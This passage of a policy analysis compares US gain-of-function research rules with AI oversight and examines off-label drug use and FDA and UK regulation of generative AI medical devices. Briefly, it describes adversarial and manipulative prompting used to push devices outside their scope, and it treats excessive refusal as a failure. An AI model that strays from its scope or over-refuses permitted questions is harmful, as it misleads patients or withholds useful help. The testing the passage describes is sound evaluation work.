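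The list was probably a reasonable place to start, because a laboratory manager can check in a minute whether a freezer contains one of 15 agents. Judging what an experiment might produce takes expertise, and the judgment can be wrong. Other countries managed without a list, however. Godbold and colleagues note that the three largest British funders of life sciences check every proposal against the same kinds of experiment, whatever the organism.

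### Purpose returns through an exemption

The US moved away from lists sooner for research that might create a pandemic virus. Guidance issued in 2017 covered any pathogen that an experiment had made likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. Review depended on the pathogen an experiment produced, so researchers could not avoid it by starting with a harmless one.

But the guidance exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development. The advisory board had suggested these only as examples of work that would seldom need review, but the drafters turned them into exemptions, so a project's purpose could once again keep it from being reviewed. In 2023, the board recommended removing the exemptions, arguing that the need for review should not depend on why someone modifies a pathogen. Epstein agrees, and adds that researchers with a worthy aim should still have to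 show that it justifies the risk.

Under this guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services, the only department that set up a review process, reviewed four projects in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of 361 biosafety professionals, 63 said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. Epstein concludes that either the specialists didn't know what the guidance covered or most of the relevant work was escaping it, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

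In May 2024, the government combined its policies into one. It dropped the vaccine and surveillance exemptions and greatly lengthened the list for ordinary dual-use research. According to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the list now included every "select agent" (a pathogen or toxin that federal law already controls) and most others that can cause serious human disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus in an interview (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

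Epstein was less happy because the drafters had removed the principle he considered most important. Under the earlier rules, scientists could not build a pandemic pathogen unless it was a credible source of a future pandemic. Without that principle, researchers could create a danger that would never have arisen naturally and justify it by what they might someday learn from it.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous research that week. In its *Implementation Update* of 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy and said it intended to suspend funding for some projects already under way.

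### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It has no list of agents and applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as those of 2012. One small change is that the second outcome, disrupting immunity, is no longer limited to disruption "without clinical or agricultural justification".

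The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. "Seeks" covers scientists who set out to produce the outcome, for whatever reason. "Has a substantial risk" covers those who don't want it but should foresee it. "Achieves" covers results even if nobody could have predicted them, so the mousepox team would have come under the policy once they saw theirs.

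Work that only might produce one of the outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund it after a review, which has five steps:

1. The lead scientist checks the proposal against the definitions and attests to the result in writing. Every federally funded life sciences project needs this check.
2. If the work may qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying for money.
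3. The funding agency checks the attestation. If it is considering the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiment so that it will not produce a banned outcome.
4. A single independent body, serving all agencies, reviews the file and makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists reported no concern.
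5. The institution's committee re-examines a funded project at least once a year. If the risk rises, the scientist stops and reports it. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the report is due within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Most work done entirely on a computer is exempt. Scientists can develop models and software, and even design new biological agents, as long as no foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent, if the result would meet one of the definitions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to have a group of agencies monitor developments in AI and biology instead of banning the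 use of AI in hazardous projects.

The exemption for computational work means that oversight begins only in the laboratory. This makes sense if agents are hard to make and designs are easy to obtain, but less sense if designs are scarce, because the file describing an agent may have been copied many times before anyone proposes to make it. The policy would not have covered the drug-discovery model that proposed thousands of toxic molecules, because its work was computational and most of the molecules were synthetic chemicals.

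A second gap may be pathogens that are not modifications of existing agents. Epstein had warned that AI design tools might eventually produce them, and suggested adding "novel" to the phrase "eradicated or extinct". The 2026 drafters added mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, but left the phrase unchanged. Most of the other outcomes describe a change in an existing agent, so reviewers may have trouble applying them to a wholly new one.

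### Horsepox under the old rules and the new

In 2016, David Evans of the University of Alberta told a World Health Organization committee that his laboratory had synthesised horsepox, a virus that scientists believed was extinct. The work became widely known in 2017, when Tonix, a US pharmaceutical company, announced that it was working with him to develop the virus as a smallpox vaccine. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the research in January 2018.

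Critics feared that the published horsepox methods could help someone recreate smallpox, which has been eradicated. Horsepox itself was less of a concern, because it closely resembles the virus used in the original smallpox vaccine and scientists think it infects only animals. In *Policy Case Study*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues think both the risk and the benefit of the work may have been overstated, because it took specialised skills that few people have and smallpox vaccines already existed.

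US dual-use policy did not apply to the horsepox project, whatever the size of the risk. *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks*, from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives three reasons: the virus was not on the list, the funding was private, and the laboratory was in Canada. Berger and colleagues found that the 2017 guidance probably wouldn't have applied even if an American laboratory had done the same work.

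| Gate | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2017 guidance | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Outside: not one of the 15 | Probably outside: not thought to infect people | Inside: any agent that can cause disease |
| Outcome | A match: recreating an extinct agent | Probably outside: vaccine work was exempt | A match, if it could also seriously harm society |
| Funding | Outside: private money | Outside: private money | Ban does not apply, though some institutions must report the work |
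| Place | Outside: Canada | Outside: Canada | Outside, unless US federal money is involved |

If an American university sought NIH funding for the same project today, the lead scientist would have to recognise that recreating an extinct agent is the seventh outcome. Reviewers would then consider the possible consequences for society, which under the policy include an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge getting out. That was the objection to the horsepox paper, and if the reviewers accepted it, NIH could not fund the work. The scientist could still point to the vaccine, because the policy allows reviewers to weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the harm. Under the 2017 guidance, a good purpose could prevent the review from happening.

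If a company paid for the project instead, the ban would not apply. But a university that receives federal money for life sciences would have to identify the work and report it to its main federal funder once a year. A company with no federal money would have no obligation, although under the policy, ignoring the rules could count against it in later applications for grants and contracts.

The new rules would still mostly not cover the original project, which a Canadian laboratory carried out with an American company's money. Read literally, the duty to report might apply to a foreign university that also receives US life sciences grants, but even then nobody could use the policy to forbid the work. The new rules would have removed the first of NTI's three obstacles and left the other two largely in place.

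The laboratory still had some oversight. Evans had contacted the Canadian authorities, and Canadian law requires institutions to plan for dual-use risks without relying on a short list of agents. Berger and colleagues also found that in the US, ordinary biosafety rules would probably have triggered a review, even though none of the rules written specifically for misuse would have covered the project. A biosafety committee reviews all work with modified genetic material, so it would at least have looked at the project. Its members might not have considered smallpox, though, since their job is to prevent accidents.

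### The costs of a broad rule

Some scientists who want tighter control of this research have criticized the 2026 policy. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

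The policy's wording gives them grounds for concern. It says an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but it doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned work from work that agencies can fund after review. In its definition of a risk mitigation plan, it also says that such a plan is not a way to allow potential gain-of-function research, although the review exists to decide which of that research can go ahead.

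The term "gain-of-function" has itself caused confusion. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, firmly denied it. Epstein traces the dispute to two meanings of the term. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review under the rules. The two policies before this one avoided the term because of this ambiguity.

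No definition can remove the need to predict an experiment's result. Some researchers objected to the older phrase "reasonably anticipated" because if they knew the result, they wouldn't need to do the experiment. Epstein answers that the only alternative is to anticipate unreasonably. But the mousepox study shows how easily experts can disagree about what was foreseeable, even afterwards. Imperiale and Casadevall add that nobody can put reliable numbers on the risks or benefits of such work. They value risk-benefit analysis mainly because it makes people discuss the experiment and improve its design.

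A broad rule also gives reviewers many more files to read. As an invented example, suppose that agencies consider 10,000 proposals in a year, 10 of which would create something dangerous. Under a broad rule, scientists flag nine of the 10 and 5% of the harmless proposals, so reviewers receive about 509 files, 500 of them harmless. Under a narrow list, scientists flag five of the 10 and 0.5% of the rest, or about 55 files. The broad rule therefore catches four more dangerous projects but requires about 454 more reviews. Those reviews might be worthwhile if one of the four projects could start a pandemic, and wasteful if the worst of them could do only local damage.

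Oversight delays research as well as taking up reviewers' time. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects that have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of catastrophe the policy is meant to prevent. Some of the halted work was on antibodies. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until the new review body existed and agencies had issued guidance, which was due within 120 days.

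The most serious objection is that the policy could leave the country less ready for the next pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping research in the broadly defined categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer would rather see money spent on safer facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

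The horsepox case partly answers Doran's question, since a rule based on 15 agents did leave a gap. But her question is harder to answer for tuberculosis. The critics' fears are also predictions, made within days or weeks of the policy's release, and the societies voicing them represent people whose work the policy restricts. How much useful research the policy stops will depend on how agencies interpret "substantial risk".

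### How far the analogy with AI goes

Scoping AI risks by capability resembles the 2026 policy, while scoping them by use resembles asking a biologist what an experiment is for. The history of dual-use research supports scoping by capability for severe harms. Reviewers could learn almost nothing about what the mousepox study would produce from its statement of purpose, which was sincere and accurate. The 2017 exemption for vaccines would probably have kept the horsepox work from being reviewed even if an American laboratory had done it with federal money. Likewise, a developer can honestly describe an AI model as a coding assistant without telling anyone much about what else it can do.

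The list of 15 agents also resembles the EU AI Act's computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Both are quick to check, but both can miss a danger that arises outside them. Such markers are still useful. OSTP had a fair reason for starting with one, and people need to know clearly whether a rule with penalties applies to them. Epstein raises this as a constitutional problem, because if Congress or an agency regulated pathogens by their properties, an American court might find the definition too vague to enforce.

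Biologists also learned to judge the product rather than the starting material. Under the 2017 guidance, work that began with a harmless microbe could produce a covered pathogen. By the same reasoning, regulators should judge a fine-tuned model by its behavior. The EU's working test instead measures how much computation the fine-tuning used.

Repeated review in biology is a good model for AI oversight. NIH once funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan on the condition that the scientists stop and report if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. NIH has said that the viruses in that project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. Whatever one thinks of the grant, the condition was a good idea because it set a measurable threshold in advance and specified what the scientists had to do if a virus crossed it. AI developers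 can likewise set a threshold score on a hacking test, decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches it, and repeat the test whenever someone adds tools or retrains the model.

AI evaluators have an easier job than biologists in one respect. A biologist who runs an experiment to find out whether it will create a dangerous virus may end up creating one. An evaluator can test a finished model in a closed setting before release and switch it off afterwards. The evaluator may still underestimate the model, and Korzekwa's worry about harm during development also applies, but testing a model usually gives better evidence than forecasting the result of an experiment.

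After the review, misuse is easier to prevent in biology than in AI. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as the novices in the Boston laboratory trial found, and the authorities can intervene at each of these points. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Someone who already has a model's weights on a laptop can use it without going through a comparable supplier.

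AI oversight would also have to cover many more parties. Epstein infers from the survey that many tens of American institutions may be doing work that could create pandemic pathogens, and each could set up a committee that knows its own laboratories. The few companies that train the most advanced AI models could do the same, but their customers and the people who have posted thousands of uncensored models online could not. An annual review of everyone who fine-tunes a model is not feasible, so most oversight has to happen before a model is released.

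The analogy is weakest on funding. The US government can control much of the country's biology research because it pays for it, and a university that loses federal funding for five years may lose its laboratories. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers. For oversight purposes, a typical AI developer resembles the horsepox project, since it is privately funded and often based in another country. The 2026 policy acknowledges in its first footnote that stopping all dangerous research in biology would require new legislation. A government that wanted to apply similar rules to AI developers would have to start with legislation.

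## Off-label use in medicine: approval for a stated purpose

Regulators approve a drug or medical device for the purpose its maker states, but mostly leave doctors free to use it for other purposes. This off-label use has been common for decades, so researchers have had time to measure how often it happens and some of the harm it causes.

The law now also relies on stated purpose when it deals with language models that answer medical questions. The effect is odder for these models, because a company that says its product has no medical purpose may not need approval at all.

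### How approval works

To sell a new drug in the US, a company chooses a condition and a group of patients to treat, and tests the drug for that use in trials. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for that use. The label states the approved use, doses and warnings, and the company generally can't advertise the drug for anything else.

The FDA controls which drugs reach the market but not how doctors prescribe them, as the insurer Coverys explains. There are good practical reasons to let doctors prescribe off-label. Trials are expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for one on an old drug that its competitors also sell cheaply. Companies often leave children and pregnant women out of trials, but these patients still need treatment. In cancer, a drug approved for one type of tumour often works against others. In such cases, off-label treatment can be the standard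 of care, and a doctor who kept strictly to the label would be treating patients badly.

Off-label use differs from contraindicated use, which a drug's label warns against. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) treat the two separately in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, a study of American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. Model cards make a similar distinction when they list a few uses as out of scope and leave most others unmentioned.

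Stated purpose matters for devices too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, a route for moderate-risk products. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and intended use is part of the comparison. If the maker later significantly changes the intended use, it has to apply again.

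### How far prescribing departs from the label

The best-known count is by Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used nationally representative data from 2001 on 160 common drugs and classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support.

About 21% of use was off-label, an estimated 150 million instances in the year. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%), or about 15% of all use of the 160 drugs. The rate of off-label use was much higher for some drugs. Doctors used gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, off-label 83% of the time, so studying only its approved use would have covered less than a fifth of its use in practice. Off-label use varied widely between drug classes, but few other characteristics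 of a drug predicted it.

Later figures vary widely with the setting. Coverys puts the off-label share at about 30% of all prescriptions. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found that off-label shares for children ranged from 3.3% in a non-clinical setting in Italy to 94% in neonatal intensive care in Ireland. *Off-Label Policy Through the Lens of Trazodone Usage and Spending* (2025) examines trazodone, which the FDA approved for depression in 1981. Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, and doctors often prescribe it for insomnia or anxiety, though its value for those conditions is uncertain.

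Approval therefore predicted use poorly, at least for some drugs. But much of the off-label use was worthwhile. If 27% of off-label use in 2001 had strong support, doctors had good evidence for prescribing off-label in about 40 million instances, and a ban would have prevented all of them. Some of the rest probably helped patients too, since evidence for a treatment is often weak only because nobody has paid for a trial.

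### Adverse events on and off the label

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) measured harm among 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The data came from a medical record system in which doctors could note why they prescribed a drug and how the treatment turned out. According to HMP Global Learning Network, about 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

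Eguale and colleagues found 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 for on-label treatment. After adjustment for other differences, the risk was 44% higher off-label (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%). The increase was concentrated in uses without strong evidence, where the risk was 54% higher. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the risk was not significantly different from on-label use. It was an estimated 10% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 12% lower to 38% higher, so a modest increase is possible.

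The gap is small in absolute terms. An extra 7.2 events per 10,000 months is about one extra event for every 116 years of off-label treatment. Some of the gap may not be due to off-label prescribing. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes a researcher, Dreischulte, who says these patients are likely to be more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why the original trials excluded them. The study counted only side effects, so a drug that didn't help the patient could still look safe.

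The published rates also show roughly how much of the total harm came from outside the label. The overall rate was 13.2, only a little above the on-label rate, so the off-label share of treatment time was about

(13.2 − 12.5) / (19.7 − 12.5) ≈ 0.10

and the off-label share of adverse events was about

0.10 × 19.7 / 13.2 ≈ 0.15

On-label use therefore produced about 85% of the adverse events. In the earlier hypothetical AI example, unintended use caused nearly all the harm because it was far more dangerous than intended use. For these drugs, off-label use was only about 1.6 times as likely to cause harm as on-label use.

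A drug does much the same thing in the body whatever the doctor prescribes it for. A pill that can damage the liver of a patient with depression can also damage the liver of a patient with insomnia, so safety trials for the approved use reveal a lot about the drug's risks in other uses, though not whether it works for them. A general-purpose model's output depends far more on the request, so tests of its letter-writing show almost nothing about its advice on chest pain.

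The other reason is that a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug. The doctor has training, can be sued, and usually sees the patient again. A young person who asks a chatbot about anxiety has no such professional involved. Medicine's experience is therefore evidence that off-label use can be tolerable when professionals control it, but it is much weaker evidence about products that anyone can use for anything.

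Eguale and colleagues recommend that future medical records capture the reason for each prescription, because nobody can monitor off-label use without it. A company that hosts a chatbot has an advantage here, because it already has the reason the user typed in.

### A disclaimer in place of approval

A drug or device approved for one purpose has at least been tested for that purpose. Language models can reach patients without any such testing. In the US, software is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, and Congress has excluded several kinds, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's position is that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such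 devices cleared.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement can keep a product outside medical device law even if people regularly ask it what is wrong with them. The legal objection is that the maker's wording then settles a question about the product's effects. Someone who uploads a blood test and asks whether to worry will get an answer regardless of the stated purpose, and may act on it.

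The objection is serious because stating a purpose doesn't reliably change what a model does, as Weissman and colleagues found with GPT-4. But the law doesn't depend only on wording either, because regulators can also look at how a company promotes its product. In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies that have treated their generative tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if their apps give patients health information "even if framed as educational".

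FDA policy has become more permissive for software that advises professionals. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes updated guidance under which the agency generally won't enforce device rules against a tool that recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The guidance also draws fine distinctions. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from established data can fall outside device law, while software that predicts an imminent event is a device.

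### The UK workshop on intended purpose

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, brought together people from industry, medicine, academia and the health service on 5 February 2026 to discuss the problem. In June it published *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which summarises the delegates' views. The agency states that the document is not MHRA policy.

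UK law also defines a device by its maker's intended purpose, as shown in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. The delegates discussed two products close to the boundary. Numan, an online healthcare provider, offers its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and wants it to explain users' blood test results. The delegates thought Nu might become a device once it interpreted a person's own medical data. TORTUS makes software that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes, which it has self-registered in the lowest risk class of device. The difficulty there was saying when tidying up a doctor's notes becomes helping with the diagnosis.

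The delegates concluded that a product's status should ultimately depend on what it does and the risks it poses, and that a maker's stated intent and simple disclaimers were not enough. They also thought "You have this disease" would probably make a product a device, while "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion, because a company could add "may" to every answer without changing what the product does, and a frightened user might well react the same way to both.

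Judging products by what they can do would make every capable chatbot a medical device, because any of them can interpret a blood test. The same would apply to every open-weight model of similar ability, although nobody could carry out a device maker's duties for all the copies. A more workable test would be what the product does in practice, including how often people ask it about symptoms and how firm its advice is. Companies that host models could measure this from their logs.

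The delegates wanted makers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to approved topics or switching off diagnosis in a tool that isn't for clinical use. But they saw that a patient whose regulated health app refuses to answer can ask the same question of a general-purpose model without those limits. The app's maker would then record less off-label use, although the patient would be no safer and possibly less safe.

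They proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would remove the incentive to switch. The serious drawback is that people with no other source of advice would lose good advice as well as bad. A ban on off-label prescribing would similarly have stopped the well-supported uses along with the rest. The proposal also would not affect a model that someone runs at home.

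Delegates also raised a problem that occurs even when everyone uses a product as intended. As TORTUS's notes prove accurate, doctors may stop checking them, even though their checks are supposed to catch the remaining errors. The delegates called this a "reliance bias paradox". A test before launch would miss it because the doctors would still be paying attention.

### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

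Sources disagree about whether the FDA has ever cleared a device built on a generative model. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have done so. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, UpDoc announced clearance on 25 June for what it described as the first medical software that uses large language models to talk to patients. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

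The FDA's records resolve most of the disagreement. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, before all three statements, and classifies it as a drug dose calculator.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, by typing or by speaking to an "UpDoc Agent". The software computes the next dose from the doctor's plan. The agency required that later changes keep this dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

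The clearance letter and the company summary published with it (FDA, 2025) add limits. Unless the doctor chooses otherwise, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc ran no clinical trial. The FDA relied on tests of the software, its security and its usability, and on a comparison with an older insulin calculator.

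The terms "language model" and "generative AI" do not appear in these documents. The company says UpDoc uses a language model, and its patent supports that claim. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the patent describes a language model that handles the conversation and a clinical algorithm that sets the dose.

The FDA has cleared a product that, according to its maker, contains a generative model, but as far as this record shows, it has not cleared one in which a generative model makes the medical decision. The clearance is therefore poor evidence of how the FDA would judge such a product, and poor evidence that the agency has examined a language model's medical advice at all.

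UpDoc's design is still instructive because the dosing software, rather than an instruction to the model, keeps it to its intended purpose. Whatever a patient persuades the agent to say, the dose should come from the doctor's rule. The agent could still cause harm by recording a glucose reading of 120 as 210, because the calculator would then apply the rule correctly to a wrong number. An evaluator who started from the intended use would probably think of that risk, so scoping by use suits the dose calculator well. It is less suited to the conversation, where patients can ask about anything.

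### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices in which the generative model does more. According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

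The paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring list four positions on the first axis:

1. Information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
2. Information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to go to an emergency department.
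3. Action under a clinician's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Both axes of the grid affect risk. Innolitics places advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low on the grid and advice on adjusting insulin high, although both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

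The grid makes disclaimers less important. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering whether "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive, and Innolitics reads the paper as saying that it doesn't. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that a conversation may begin with general information and become more directive. The agency is also considering whether products for patients are riskier than products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It treats sending too many or too few people for urgent care as a safety problem.

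### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA can't test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, and it points out that nobody tests doctors that way either. Medical schools and licensing boards examine a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skill, supervise the doctor in practice, and assume competence carries over to new cases. The agency suggests a similar approach for generative AI devices, with benchmarks first and then evidence from clinical settings.

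Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks, in four groups.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, asking the right questions, calculating doses, explaining clearly |
| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question, and working equally well for different groups of patients |
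| Agentic conduct | Planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, pausing for a person before an irreversible step |

The comparison with doctors is sensible, but exams predict less about a model than about a doctor. A medical exam predicts a doctor's performance partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually handle easier ones and talk to patients. Models' abilities are much less even, and in the Oxford-led trial their exam scores were a poor guide to how well their users did.

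The clinical evidence is supposed to fill that gap, but whether it does depends on the kind of evidence. The FDA describes five approaches: running the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside real care, having trained actors play patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Past data and silent running can't show whether patients misunderstand an answer, because no patient sees one. Actors can show it only if their scripts include the vague and incomplete descriptions that real people give. If the developer of a product that talks directly to patients used only the cheaper methods, it could repeat the mistake that the Oxford trial exposed.

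### The role that intended use keeps

In the FDA's scheme, a device's intended use still helps determine which benchmarks apply and what counts as a pass. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the testing covers the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, not the underlying model. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency as wanting makers to evaluate a device "for its specific intended use".

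The benchmark for staying within scope comes closest to testing off-label use. Testers would use adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations to try to push the device outside its stated purpose, and a device that refused too much would also fail. This improves on a disclaimer because it measures how often a device strays. It does not measure how much harm follows, and a developer would need both figures to estimate the risk.

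Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not help developers decide whether a generative function is a device in the first place. A company could therefore avoid the FDA's examination entirely by successfully arguing that its product has no medical purpose, and products that avoid it this way may have far more users than those that are examined.

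For devices, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model that will soon change. Lenz (2026) is more sceptical, writing in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the new terms mostly rename familiar kinds of testing.

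Monitoring would work better for frequent errors than for rare ones, which a clinician reading a random sample of conversations would probably miss. Reviewers would do better to search for conversations about chest pain or insulin, or ones in which the device went beyond its intended scope.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could confidentially describe the model's training data, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. This would give the FDA some evidence about the model itself, in a process that otherwise examines one product at a time, and would help device makers whose supplier changes the underlying model. The agency acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

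Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.
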